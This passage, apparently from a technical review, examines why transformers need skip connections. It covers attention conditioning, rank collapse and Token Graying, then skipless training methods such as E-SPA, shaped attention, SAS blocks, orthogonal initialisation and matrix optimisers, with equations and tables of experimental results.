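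When attention is nearly uniform, the correction passes on almost no signal, because $A^\perp$ is then close to zero. It also cannot help a layer whose incoming tokens are already identical, because subtracting a constant matrix leaves the derivative $\mathrm{diag}(a)-aa^\top$ unchanged, so the query gradient is still zero. The correction can help only by keeping the tokens distinct before they reach later layers. Nait Saada and colleagues cite existing designs that make similar subtractions and train well, but they ran their own experiments only at initialisation.

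### The case for poor conditioning

In *Always Skip Attention*, Ji and colleagues argue instead that attention is inherently ill-conditioned, meaning that the ratio of its output's largest singular value to its smallest is very large. They argue that the skip connection mainly serves to reduce that ratio.

Poor conditioning slows gradient descent because the step size has to be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature. If the inputs to a linear layer have singular values of 1 and 0.001, the curvature of a squared-error loss differs a million-fold between the two directions. With a step size that keeps the first direction stable, gradient descent then needs about a million iterations to make comparable progress in the second.

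This applies directly to the value weights. The derivative of the attention output with respect to $W^V$ has the same singular values as $AX$, apart from repetitions. If the two rows of $AX$ are $(1, 0.001)$ and $(1,-0.001)$, gradient descent quickly learns what the two outputs should have in common but takes about a million times longer to learn how they should differ. Poor conditioning can therefore slow the training of weights that have large gradients, long before the tokens become identical. Vanishing query and key gradients don't explain this slowdown.

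Ji and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, three heads and 192 dimensions. On CIFAR-10, removing the skips around the MLPs lowered accuracy by about 2%, while removing the skips around attention lowered it by about 22%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, the loss of the model without attention skips diverged after 30 epochs. Removing the skips from ConvMixer, which mixes image patches by convolution instead of attention, changed its accuracy by less than 0.2%, so mixing information between patches without a skip is not enough to cause the failure.

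They also measured a ViT-Tiny trained with all its skips. The condition number of the attention output was around $10^6$ before adding the skip and around $10^3$ afterwards. For the MLP, it was around $10^3$ both before and after. These measurements come from a network that had learned to rely on its skips, so they don't establish how well conditioned a network trained without skips would be.

The theory is weaker than the experiments. It drops the softmax, which makes the attention output $XW^Q(W^K)^\top X^\top XW^V$. Because $X$ appears three times, the condition number $\kappa$ satisfies

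$$\kappa(\text{output}) \le C\,\kappa(X)^3,$$

whereas for a linear MLP the bound has only $\kappa(X)$. But an upper bound can't prove that the output is badly conditioned. Ji and colleagues also take $C$ to be close to 1, although it is the product of the condition numbers of three random matrices. A random 192-by-192 matrix typically has a condition number of about 700, so $C$ would be over $10^8$.

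According to a second proposition, adding the skip greatly improves the conditioning, but the proof only compares two upper bounds, and the claim can fail. For example, if the attention output is $XM$ and $M$ is the identity, adding the skip gives $2X$, which has the same condition number as $X$. The measurements on trained models are better evidence that skips help.

### Token Graying

Ji and colleagues then tried to improve the conditioning of the input itself, with a method called Token Graying. It decomposes the matrix of image tokens into singular vectors and singular values, divides the singular values by the largest, raises them to a power $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and rebuilds the matrix. With $\epsilon=0.5$, singular values of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 become 1, 0.32 and 0.03, which cuts the condition number from 1,000 to 32.

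On ViT-Base, a larger model that they trained on ImageNet-1K, the method gave these results:

| $\epsilon$ | Average log condition number entering attention | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No Token Graying | 6.72 | 81.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.64 | 81.2 |
| 0.8 | 6.47 | 81.2 |
| 0.7 | 6.15 | 81.4 |
| 0.6 | 5.73 | 81.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.29 | 81.0 |

The decomposition made training about six times slower. A faster version applies the same power to the coefficients of a discrete cosine transform, which represents the tokens as a sum of waves. Training with this version took 0.732 days, compared with 0.723 without Token Graying, and accuracy improved by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points across five vision models. *Always Skip Attention (Supplementary Material)* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) also reports that both versions improved the spectrum of the attention block's Jacobian, which supports using token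 conditioning as a proxy for the Jacobian's conditioning.

These gains are weak evidence for the larger claim. Accuracy returned to its baseline at the best-conditioned setting, so better conditioning didn't reliably improve accuracy. Amplifying an image's weaker components could also help simply by making fine detail easier to learn. Most importantly, every model kept its skip connections, so the experiments didn't test whether better conditioning could replace them.

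### One cause or two?

Rank collapse always causes poor conditioning. When tokens are nearly identical, the largest singular value reflects what they share, and the others can be no larger than their differences. Dong and colleagues' recursion cubes the distance between tokens, and Ji and colleagues' bound cubes the condition number, which grows as that distance shrinks. Both bounds are cubic because queries, keys and values each contain a factor of $X$.

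Full rank does not protect against poor conditioning, just as it does not protect against rank collapse. *Enhancing Transformers Through Conditioned Embedded Tokens* (2025) notes that randomly initialised attention matrices have full rank with probability 1, but still aims to improve their conditioning. To this extent, poor conditioning is an incomplete form of rank collapse.

But a matrix can be badly conditioned while its tokens remain far apart. For the tokens $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0.001)$, the relative distance from identical rows is almost 1, the maximum, yet the condition number is 3,000. The tokens lie almost in a plane, so the singular value for the direction out of that plane is small.

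Random attention matrices have both problems. In the 128-token example, the largest singular value is about 18 times the second largest, and this gap makes the tokens more alike. The second largest is several hundred times the smallest, as in any random square matrix of that size. Most of the condition number therefore comes from the spread among the smaller singular values, which has little to do with tokens becoming alike. Ji and colleagues report only the condition number, so their figure of $10^6$ could reflect either problem.

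The condition number of the output also does not reveal one-hot attention. If every token attends entirely to a different token, the attention matrix only reorders them, and its condition number is 1, the best possible value. The query and key gradients are still zero.

Removing the skips can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict that it will harm attention more than the MLPs. The successful remedies don't distinguish between them either. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* makes every singular value of the attention matrix equal to 1, which both preserves the differences between tokens and gives perfect conditioning. In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji and colleagues train skipless transformers from an initialisation that improves the conditioning of the block's Jacobian, but better conditioning may also preserve those differences.

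A more informative test would change only one of the two properties. The correction in *Mind the Gap* comes close, because it removes the pull towards a common vector but makes the attention matrix exactly singular, so its condition number is infinite. If a skipless transformer trained well with that correction, the overall condition number of the attention matrix could not be the decisive obstacle.

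## Training vanilla transformers by reshaping attention at the start

Bobby He and colleagues were the first to train deep transformers without skip connections or normalisation. They worked out which attention matrices would keep the tokens distinct at initialisation, then modified softmax attention to produce those matrices. Their models trained about five times more slowly than ordinary transformers, so keeping the tokens distinct at the start replaces only part of what skip connections do.

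### What the attention matrices must satisfy

Take a pure attention network in which all the heads of a layer share one attention matrix. After $l$ layers the tokens are

$$X_l = A_l A_{l-1}\cdots A_1\, X_0\, W,$$

where $W$ is the product of all the value and output matrices. If each of those starts as a random orthogonal matrix, $W$ is orthogonal too and preserves all lengths and angles. The kernel matrix $\Sigma_l = X_lX_l^\top/d$ then depends only on the input and the attention matrices:

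$$\Sigma_l = \Pi_l\,\Sigma_0\,\Pi_l^\top, \qquad \Pi_l = A_l A_{l-1}\cdots A_1.$$

This formula is exact at any width, whereas most signal propagation formulas hold only for very wide networks. He and colleagues derive three requirements from it:

- The kernel matrix must stay well behaved at every depth. Its diagonal entries, the squared token lengths, must not explode or vanish, and its other entries must not catch up with them, since that would be rank collapse.
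- No entry of $A_l$ can be negative, because a softmax produces only positive weights.
- $A_l$ must be lower triangular, so that no token receives information from later ones.

Setting every $A_l$ to the identity satisfies all three conditions, but a softmax can only produce the identity by saturating, which stops the gradient from reaching the query and key weights.

Their first method, Value-SkipInit, avoids saturation by adding the identity outside the softmax:

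$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \big(\alpha I + \beta A(X)\big)XW^V,$$

where the trainable scalars start at $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. While $\beta$ is zero the queries and keys get no gradient, but $\beta$ itself does, so they can begin to learn after the first update. He and colleagues treat this method as a baseline, partly because identity attention ignores the order of the tokens and partly because the added term resembles a skip connection.

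### A product that telescopes

Their main methods use attention matrices that do mix tokens. To control the product of many such matrices, they choose

$$A_l = L_l L_{l-1}^{-1},$$

where every $L_l$ is lower triangular. Each inverse cancels the factor before it, which leaves $\Pi_l = L_lL_0^{-1}$. In a wide network, the random embeddings of different tokens are nearly orthogonal, so $\Sigma_0$ and $L_0$ can both be the identity, and

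$$\Sigma_l = L_lL_l^\top.$$

The design problem is now much easier. One chooses the desired kernel matrix for each layer and uses a Cholesky factorisation to write it as a lower triangular matrix times its transpose. The only remaining check is that $A_l$ has no negative entries.

He and colleagues found two suitable families of kernel matrices, which they call Signal Preserving Attention (SPA). In the uniform version, U-SPA, every pair of different tokens has the same similarity $\rho_l$. In the exponential version, E-SPA, similarity falls with the distance between positions:

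$$(\Sigma_l)_{ij} = e^{-\gamma_l|i-j|}.$$

They proved that the entries of $A_l$ are non-negative as long as $\rho_l$ never falls, or $\gamma_l$ never rises, from one block to the next. The tokens still become more alike with depth, but only up to a level set in advance by the final values, which default to $\rho_L=0.8$ and $\gamma_L=0.005$. With $\gamma_L=0.005$, neighbouring tokens in a 512-token sequence end with a similarity of 0.995 and the two most distant tokens with 0.08. The average over all pairs is about 0.50.

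### Two tokens and two layers

Suppose two orthogonal tokens pass through two U-SPA layers, which should raise their similarity from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.8. The Cholesky factors for the two target kernels are

$$L_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.866\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $L_0=I$, the attention matrices are

$$A_1 = L_1, \qquad A_2 = L_2L_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.454&0.693\end{pmatrix}.$$

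We can check the final kernel by computing it from the previous one, whose off-diagonal entry is 0.5. The new similarity is $0.454 + 0.5\times0.693 = 0.80$, and the second token's squared length is $0.454^2 + 0.693^2 + 2\times0.5\times0.454\times0.693 = 1.00$. Both match the target. With ordinary causal attention and equal weights, the similarity would have gone to 0.71 and then 0.95.

The second rows sum to 1.366 and 1.147, so a softmax can't produce them directly. He and colleagues therefore write each matrix as $A=DP$, where $D$ is diagonal and holds the row sums, and the rows of $P$ sum to one. They then add the logarithm of $P$ to the attention scores as a fixed bias:

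$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = D\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B\right)XW^V, \qquad B = \log P.$$

The query weights start at zero, so all the query-key scores are zero and the softmax returns exactly $P$. For the first layer of the example, the second row of $P$ is $(0.366, 0.634)$. The product of these two entries determines how strongly the softmax output changes with its scores. It is 0.23, close to its maximum of 0.25. Gradients therefore reach the query weights immediately, and the key weights once the queries are no longer zero.

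At the start of training, the rescaling $D$ replaces normalisation. Without it, the second token's vector would shrink to 73% of its length in the first layer. $D$ stays fixed, so it can't correct the lengths if training changes the attention weights. In E-SPA, the bias on most earlier tokens falls linearly with distance, much as it does in ALiBi, an existing method of encoding position.

He and colleagues' derivation treats each MLP as if it left the kernel unchanged, because accounting for the MLPs could require negative attention weights. This approximation is accurate only if the MLP's nonlinear function is close to linear. For most of their skipless models, they used a GELU function that an earlier method, Deep Kernel Shaping, had made more linear. They also corrected for repeated tokens, whose embeddings are identical from the start.

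### How well the models trained

The main experiments used 36-block models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Without skips, an unmodified transformer got stuck at a training loss of about 7.5 even when it kept its normalisation layers. Guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4, so the model may have learned little more than how common each token is. Making its MLPs more linear didn't help. Models using each of the three attention methods did train, and the table gives their losses after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs.

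| Attention, no skip connections | Loss with normalisation | Loss without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| E-SPA | 2.99 | 2.79 |
| U-SPA | 3.17 | 2.99 |
| Value-SkipInit | 3.20 | 3.26 |

A standard Pre-LN transformer reached 1.76 in the same number of steps, so these models were trainable but far behind.

Two further tests suggest that attention wasn't the only problem. With a sigmoid activation in the MLP, even E-SPA stayed at about 7.4, so a poor choice of MLP can stop training even after the attention has been repaired. When He and colleagues restored one skip at a time, skipless attention and skipless MLPs slowed training by similar amounts, and removing both skips was worse than removing either. In *Always Skip Attention*, removing the attention skip did much more damage than removing the MLP skip, but those models had unmodified attention.

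The next experiments used C4, a large collection of web text on which the models didn't overfit. A 32-block vanilla transformer with E-SPA needed about five times as many iterations to match the standard model's training loss. On five common-sense reasoning tests, the standard model beat all the skipless ones after equal training. With four to six times as much training, E-SPA scored higher on two of the five.

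Deeper vanilla models also needed long training before their extra blocks paid off. These are the WikiText-103 training losses for narrower E-SPA models:

| Training steps | 36 blocks | 72 blocks | 108 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

The 72-block model overtook the 36-block one only in the longest run. The 108-block model still showed no gain, although the gap had narrowed from 0.30 to 0.01.

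Restoring the skips removed the speed penalty. He and colleagues used normalised skips, in which the squared weights of the skip and the branch add to one. With these and E-SPA, a model without normalisation layers reached a validation perplexity of 24.7 on C4 after 50,000 steps, matching the standard transformer. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) Ordinary attention with normalised skips and no normalisation layers reached 25.1, so most of the improvement came from the normalised skips and only a little from reshaping attention.

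### Shaped attention

Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, add an identity term to the attention of a network that keeps its skip connections but has no normalisation layers. Their attention matrix is

$$A = I + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\tau}\right) - \frac1T\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad \tau = \tau_0\sqrt{d\,d_k}.$$

Subtracting the uniform matrix removes the leading term of the softmax when $\tau$ is large. That term doesn't shrink as $\tau$ grows, so if it stayed, every layer would pull the tokens together substantially. *Mind the Gap* makes the same subtraction, which leaves almost no signal when attention is nearly uniform. Here, the identity restores that signal. The larger divisor, with its extra factor of $\sqrt d$, keeps the change in each layer small enough for the total to stay finite as depth and width grow together. In simulations of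 150-layer networks, leaving out any of the three changes caused the similarities or the lengths of the tokens to degenerate.

The mixed matrix from the earlier three-token example shrinks every difference between tokens to a quarter of its size. Its shaped version has $7/6$ on the diagonal and $-1/12$ elsewhere, so it leaves the mean token unchanged and enlarges every difference by a quarter. No weighted average could enlarge every difference, so allowing negative weights removes a restriction that He and colleagues had accepted. With a causal mask, row $i$ subtracts $1/i$ from each permitted weight instead of $1/T$.

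Noci and colleagues trained shaped models of 18 and 24 blocks to predict masked words. In one version, the multipliers on the identity and uniform terms were trainable. In the other, these terms faded to zero over the first 4,000 steps, which left ordinary softmax attention with weighted skips and no normalisation. Both versions roughly matched a Pre-LN baseline after 100,000 steps. At 24 blocks, the fading version had a test loss of 2.00, against 2.01 for the baseline. Reshaping attention may therefore matter only early in training, at least in networks with real skip connections.

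At a learning rate of 0.001, attention entropy collapsed in the baseline but not in the fading version. This difference is hard to attribute to the identity term, because the shaped models also had weaker branches and smaller initial query and key weights, either of which could have kept the attention scores from growing.

### Recovering the lost speed

*Simplifying Transformer Blocks* applies shaped attention to blocks without an attention skip. Each head uses

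$$\alpha I + \beta A(X) - \gamma C,$$

where $C$ is the value of $A(X)$ when all the query-key scores are zero, and the three scalars are trainable and start at 1. Because the query weights start at zero, the last two terms cancel and the attention matrix begins as the identity. On a dataset of Python code, 18-block models of this kind still trained more slowly than Pre-LN models, although their MLPs had skips.

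He and Hofmann looked for the cause in the value and output weights. If attention is the identity and one ignores the MLPs, the network just multiplies its input by a long chain of these matrices. Such deep linear networks are known to train slowly without skips. A skip connection also has the effect of lowering the learning rate. To see why, write a weight matrix as

$$W = U + \beta V,$$

with $U$ fixed and $V$ trainable. The gradient for $V$ is $\beta$ times the gradient for $W$, and a change in $V$ changes $W$ by only $\beta$ times as much. One step of gradient descent therefore moves $W$ only $\beta^2$ times as far as it would if $W$ were trained directly. With the AdamW optimiser, which cancels one of the factors, it is about $\beta$ times as far. A Pre-LN skip shrinks the relative contribution of each branch and so slows its weights in a similar way.

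Restricting how far the value and output matrices could move from their initial values recovered most of the lost speed, and lowering the learning rate for those matrices also helped. Starting the matrices at the identity instead of at random orthogonal matrices closed nearly all of the remaining gap, even when the matrices stayed fixed. The final loss was 1.194 with trainable matrices and 1.178 with matrices fixed at the identity. When the weight given to each learned matrix was also trainable, it fell almost to zero everywhere except in the first layer's values.

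This is evidence that much of the fivefold slowdown had little to do with attention weights. The matrices responsible act on each token separately, and at initialisation they preserve the similarities between tokens equally well whether they are random orthogonal matrices or the identity.

Fixing these matrices also makes them unnecessary. The resulting block, called SAS, drops the attention skip and almost all value and output weights but keeps the MLP skip. Removing that skip as well proved harder. With attention and the MLP in sequence, the learning rate had to be ten times smaller for stable training, and more linear activation functions didn't help. He and Hofmann instead ran the two operations side by side on the same input:

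$$X' = \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{norm}(X)) + \beta_{\mathrm{FF}}\,\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(X)),$$

with $\beta_{\mathrm{FF}}$ starting at about 0.1. They call this block SAS-P.

They compared the blocks in a BERT-style model trained for 24 hours on one consumer graphics card, then fine-tuned it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Block | Parameters | Relative training speed | GLUE score |
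|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 120 million | 1.00 | 78.9 |
| Value-SkipInit | 120 million | 0.95 | 78.0 |
| SAS | 101 million | 1.09 | 78.4 |
| SAS-P | 101 million | 1.16 | 78.3 |

The differences in GLUE score are within the variation between runs. Value-SkipInit nearly caught up during fine-tuning despite much slower pretraining, so the scores are weak evidence of which block trains best.

The simplified blocks also learned as much per step as Pre-LN at a depth of 72 blocks, whereas Value-SkipInit trained more slowly at that depth than at 18 blocks. However, the models had 100 to 300 million parameters, and the longest run on code used only about two billion tokens.

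Normalisation was harder to remove. Without it, SAS-P ran 20% faster than Pre-LN but learned slightly less per step, and a few sequences produced invalid numbers during fine-tuning. The paper's best results come from skipless transformers that keep normalisation rather than vanilla ones.

### Is the identity term a hidden skip connection?

One can object that these methods only move the skip connection inside attention. Expanding the two formulas shows how far this is true. Value-SkipInit computes

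$$\alpha\,XW^VW^O + \beta\,A(X)\,XW^VW^O,$$

whereas a weighted skip gives

$$\alpha X + \beta\,A(X)\,XW^VW^O.$$

Value-SkipInit differs from a skip connection only in that its identity path goes through the value and output matrices. If these are orthogonal, they don't affect the similarities between tokens, so the path protects against rank collapse much as a skip would. But the input has to pass through a trainable matrix in every layer, and He and Hofmann attributed the slow training to this.

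Their solution strengthens the objection. Once the value and output matrices are the identity, the first term is simply $\alpha X$. In SAS-P without normalisation, each block after the first therefore computes

$$X' = \alpha X + (\beta A - \gamma C)X + \beta_{\mathrm{FF}}\,\mathrm{MLP}(X),$$

apart from the separate scalars for each head. This is a block with a weighted skip around both attention and the MLP. It also suggests why the parallel arrangement succeeded where the sequential one failed, since the identity term now bypasses the MLP as well.

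He and Hofmann found that these weights behaved differently in a Pre-LN model with a conventional attention skip. The value and output matrices moved away from the identity during training, and fixing them at the identity slightly hurt performance. But that model also used ordinary attention without the subtraction of $C$, so the contrast doesn't show that the identity term and a skip work differently.

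A real skip lets an attention layer subtract the mean token from every token, which an identity inside attention can't do. If attention is uniform and the value and output matrices multiply to $-I$, a layer with a skip outputs each token minus the mean token, which removes everything the tokens share. With the identity inside attention, the same matrices only reverse the sign of the output and leave every similarity unchanged. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) treats the two as separate terms for this reason. It shows that, with skips and normalisation, suitable value and output weights can keep a given set of tokens from becoming alike even under uniform attention.

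The objection applies less to E-SPA, which has no separate identity term. Every weight comes from the softmax, so training can override the initial preference for a token's own position by changing the queries and keys. That preference is still strong, since in a 36-block model a token late in a 512-token sequence puts about 65% of its attention on itself in the first block and 88% in the last. He and colleagues also set the decay rates so that the diagonal of $A_l$ is the same in every block, and compare this to using a constant skip weight.

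E-SPA nevertheless trained better than Value-SkipInit, which starts with a complete identity path, so imitating a skip connection more closely isn't always better. Part of E-SPA's advantage comes from encoding position. Without a separate position encoding, the vanilla models reached validation perplexities of 22.1 with E-SPA and 34.4 with Value-SkipInit. Adding one narrowed the gap, with perplexities of 20.0 and 27.5.

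E-SPA is therefore the best evidence here that a deep transformer can learn without a skip connection or an equivalent component, though it still depends on a fixed bias and rescaling. Ji and colleagues describe a later method that changes the initial weights and the optimiser, and scales the attention scores by a depth-dependent factor.

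## Training skipless transformers with well-conditioned weights and matrix optimisers

He et al. trained models without skip connections by changing the attention formula, but their E-SPA models needed about five times as many training steps as ordinary transformers. Ji et al. keep standard softmax attention and instead change the starting weights and the optimiser. In *Cutting the Skip*, this made a 12-layer vision transformer without skip connections as accurate as one with them. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, they extend the approach to 24-layer language models, which scored slightly lower than ordinary ones. These models keep their normalisation layers, so they don't show that a transformer can do without skip connections and normalisation at the same time.

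### The Jacobian of a skipless block

*Cutting the Skip* builds on the claim by Ji and colleagues, in *Always Skip Attention*, that attention is inherently ill-conditioned. It follows the gradient back through all the layers. Let $S_i$ be the Jacobian of layer $i$'s attention and $M_i$ that of its MLP. In an $L$-layer network with skips, the derivative of the final output with respect to layer $\ell$'s attention weights $\theta_\ell$ is

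$$\left[\prod_{i=L}^{\ell+1}(I+M_i)(I+S_i)\right](I+M_\ell)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{MHA}_\ell}{\partial\theta_\ell}.$$

Without skips, every identity matrix disappears:

$$\left[\prod_{i=L}^{\ell+1}M_iS_i\right]M_\ell\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{MHA}_\ell}{\partial\theta_\ell}.$$

The condition number of a product of matrices can be as large as the product of their condition numbers. In a 12-layer model, the gradient for the first layer passes through 11 attention Jacobians. If each has a condition number of only 10, together they could stretch some directions $10^{11}$ times more than others.

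Adding the identity usually improves conditioning. A Jacobian that multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.001 has a condition number of 1,000, but with the skip the factors become 2 and 1.001, which lowers it to about 2. The skip can also make conditioning worse, since it turns perfectly conditioned factors of 1 and −1 into 2 and 0. Ji and colleagues also assume that the whole network is no worse conditioned than its worst sub-block. They show that this holds approximately if the sub-blocks' Jacobians barely overlap and are about equally large, but they don't check whether real networks meet those conditions.

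### Initial weights that improve it

To find what makes $S_i$ ill-conditioned, write the attention output as $AXW$ with $W=W^VW^O$, and change the tokens slightly by $dX$. The output changes by

$$A\,dX\,W + dA\,X\,W.$$

The first term is the effect of changing the tokens while the attention weights stay fixed, and the second is the effect of the attention weights changing. The condition number of the first term equals the product of the condition numbers of $A$ and $W$, so both matrices need to be well conditioned.

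For $W$, Ji and colleagues draw a random square matrix, decompose it into $U\Sigma V^\top$, and discard the singular values in $\Sigma$. They then set $W^V=cU$ and $W^O=cV^\top$. The product $c^2UV^\top$ has equal singular values, so its condition number is 1.

For $A$, the problem is that small random query and key weights make attention almost uniform, and a uniform matrix has rank 1. They therefore choose the query and key weights so that

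$$W^Q(W^K)^\top = \alpha Z + \beta I,$$

where $Z$ is random with entries of variance $1/d$. The term $\beta I$ makes each token tend to score highest with itself, which moves $A$ towards the identity. Trockman and Kolter had proposed this scheme in 2023 under the name mimetic initialisation, and Ji and colleagues add the argument from conditioning. In their simulation with ten tokens, strengthening the diagonal of the scores lowered the condition number of $A$ from about 730 to 1.1.

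The proof that all of $S_i$ is well conditioned requires the second term, which contains $dA$, to be small. That term includes the softmax derivative, so making it small also weakens the gradient to the query and key weights.

A simplified case shows the trade-off. Suppose there are $T$ tokens and each one's score with itself exceeds its score with every other token by $\gamma$. The condition number of $A$ is then

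$$\kappa(A)=\frac{e^\gamma+T-1}{e^\gamma-1}.$$

The table uses 197 tokens, the usual number for a vision transformer with 224-pixel images, and repeats the same attention matrix in all 12 layers. The last column gives the derivative of a token's attention weight on itself with respect to the matching score. This derivative can be at most 0.25.

| $\gamma$ | Weight on itself | Condition number, one layer | Condition number, 12 layers | Softmax derivative |
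|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 564 | about $10^{33}$ | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 26,000 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 0.009 |
| 15 | 0.9999 | 1.0001 | 1.001 | 0.00006 |

Attention that looks well conditioned in one layer can still be very poorly conditioned over 12 layers. A gap of around 8 keeps the whole stack well conditioned and leaves a usable gradient, but a gap of 15 leaves almost no gradient. Here the condition number is also the factor by which attention shrinks the differences between tokens relative to their mean, so this initialisation protects against rank collapse too.

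The scale of the value and output weights may also matter. Ji and colleagues use $c=3$, which in a 768-dimensional model makes the entries about five times as large as random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. The normalisation before the MLP cancels this factor, so it doesn't affect what the network computes at the start. But the size of an AdamW step doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so these matrices change about five times more slowly relative to their size. He and Hofmann recovered most of their skipless models' lost training speed by slowing the updates to these same matrices. Some of the benefit that Ji and colleagues attribute to conditioning may therefore come from slower updates, although they report that the results aren't very sensitive to $c$.

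### Image classification

The main test used ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, on ImageNet-1K. The skipless models had no skip connections around attention or the MLPs, and with the new initialisation their MLP weights also started as scaled orthogonal matrices. Ji and colleagues trained with AdamW and with SOAP, one of several optimisers that treat the gradient of a weight matrix as a matrix. AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient separately. SOAP first rotates the gradient into directions that it estimates from past gradients, so it can speed up progress in weak directions that don't line up with individual entries.

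| Model | Accuracy with AdamW (%) | Accuracy with SOAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With skips | 80.3 | 80.1 |
| Skipless, standard initial weights | 61.4 | 77.0 |
| Skipless, new initial weights | 78.1 | 80.8 |

With AdamW, removing the skips lowered accuracy by 18.9 percentage points. Changing only the optimiser recovered 15.6 points, and changing only the initial weights recovered 16.7. These gains overlap heavily, which suggests that the two changes address much the same problem. With both changes, the skipless model learned as fast per epoch as the model with skips. Its accuracy was half a point higher, but that difference is too small to mean much with one reported accuracy per setting.

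The unmodified skipless model still reached 61.4%, so at this depth removing the skip connections slowed learning but did not stop it. Twelve layers is therefore a milder test than the 36-block language models that He and colleagues could not train without changing attention.

### Segmentation and object discovery

To test whether skipless models learn better features, Ji and colleagues trained the smaller ViT-Small with DINO, which trains a model without labels to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. They then froze the model and used its features for two tasks. In segmentation, a linear classifier labelled each part of an image. In object discovery, the TokenCut algorithm located the main object by grouping similar tokens.

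Higher scores in the table are better. The segmentation results combine features from several layers, and the object discovery results use each model's best layer.

| Model and training length | VOC2012 segmentation | COCO-Stuff segmentation | ADE20K segmentation | VOC2012 objects | COCO20k objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips, AdamW, 300 epochs | 61.6 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 21.2 |
| Skipless, AdamW, 300 epochs | 65.4 | 28.0 | 26.3 | 53.5 | 36.5 |
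| Skips, SOAP, 300 epochs | 61.3 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 49.4 | 27.5 |
| Skipless, SOAP, 300 epochs | 59.5 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 63.2 | 46.7 |
| Skipless, SOAP, 200 epochs | 64.8 | 27.6 | 25.6 | 68.1 | 54.1 |

The skipless models were clearly better at object discovery, but the segmentation results are mixed. With SOAP, the skipless model was worse on all three datasets after 300 epochs but better on all three after 200. Ji and colleagues tested the models with skips only at 300 epochs, so the comparison at 200 may favour the skipless model if longer training also harms the features of models with skips.

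They also found that a nine-layer skipless model beat the 12-layer model with skips at object discovery, by 34.8 to 32.3 on VOC2012. Both used AdamW, however, and switching the 12-layer model to SOAP raised its score to 49.4. Skipless models benefit from depth, as going from nine layers to 12 raised their ADE20K segmentation score from 24.4 to 27.0. Without a similar test of models with skips, we can't tell whether skipless models benefit more.

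### Language models with 24 layers

In the quantisation study, Ji and colleagues write that their earlier method struggles in networks deeper than about 12 layers. They trained language models with 24 layers, 768 dimensions and 194 million parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. The blocks follow the design of the LLaMA language models, with RMSNorm before each operation. Their recipe has three parts:

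- All the main weight matrices start as scaled orthogonal matrices. Within each head, the query and key matrices start out nearly equal, so that tokens again attend mostly to themselves.
- A matrix optimiser replaces AdamW. They tried Muon, SOAP and KL Shampoo, and KL Shampoo reached the lowest loss.
- In layer $\ell$, the attention scores are multiplied by $1.1^{-\ell}$.

Orthogonal initial weights and KL Shampoo were both essential. With standard initial weights and KL Shampoo, the loss got stuck near 7.38 within the first 1,000 steps at all three learning rates tried. With orthogonal weights and AdamW, the best stable run reached only 6.48 after 20,000 steps, while the full recipe reached about 2.67. In the 12-layer vision models, by contrast, either change alone recovered most of the lost accuracy.

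If the gradient of a weight matrix is $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon moves the weights in the direction $-UV^\top$, so the update is equally large in every singular direction. Ji and colleagues argue that such updates keep an orthogonal matrix $W$ close to orthogonal. For a learning rate $\eta$, one Muon step changes $WW^\top$ by order $\eta$, whereas a step using only the sign of each gradient entry, a simple model of Adam, can change it by order $\eta\sqrt d$.

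Part of that difference comes from step length, because at the same learning rate the sign-based step is $\sqrt d$ times longer. If the two steps had the same length and the signs were random, the largest singular value of the sign-based step would be only about twice that of the other step. The bound also covers only one step, so it can't guarantee that the weights stay near-orthogonal over 50,000 steps.

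*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) goes further and suggests that Muon acts as an implicit skip connection. A skip could use any orthogonal matrix in place of the identity and still preserve the input, and Muon adds a nearly orthogonal matrix to the weights at every step. The paper presents this as an intuition and doesn't claim mathematical equivalence. The failed run with standard initial weights counts against a strong version of the idea, although that run used KL Shampoo, not Muon. A skip preserves the input from the first step, while an optimiser has to build up a similar path during training.

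### The puzzle of the attention temperature

The depth-dependent factor spreads attention more evenly in later layers. By layer 24, it shrinks the scores to a tenth of their original size. If each 64-dimensional head divides its scores by $\sqrt{64}$, a rough estimate for unrelated tokens is that a token late in a 512-token sequence puts about half its attention on itself in the first layer and 0.4% in the last. Uniform attention would give 0.2%.

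At initialisation, this should make the tokens merge faster in the last layers. It also conflicts with the random energy calculation, in which tokens need larger query and key weights to stay distinct as they become more similar. Ji and colleagues say the factor is meant to prevent attention from saturating or collapsing with depth, and they found that it lowered the training loss. They don't report how similar the tokens became, so it is unclear why the factor helps.

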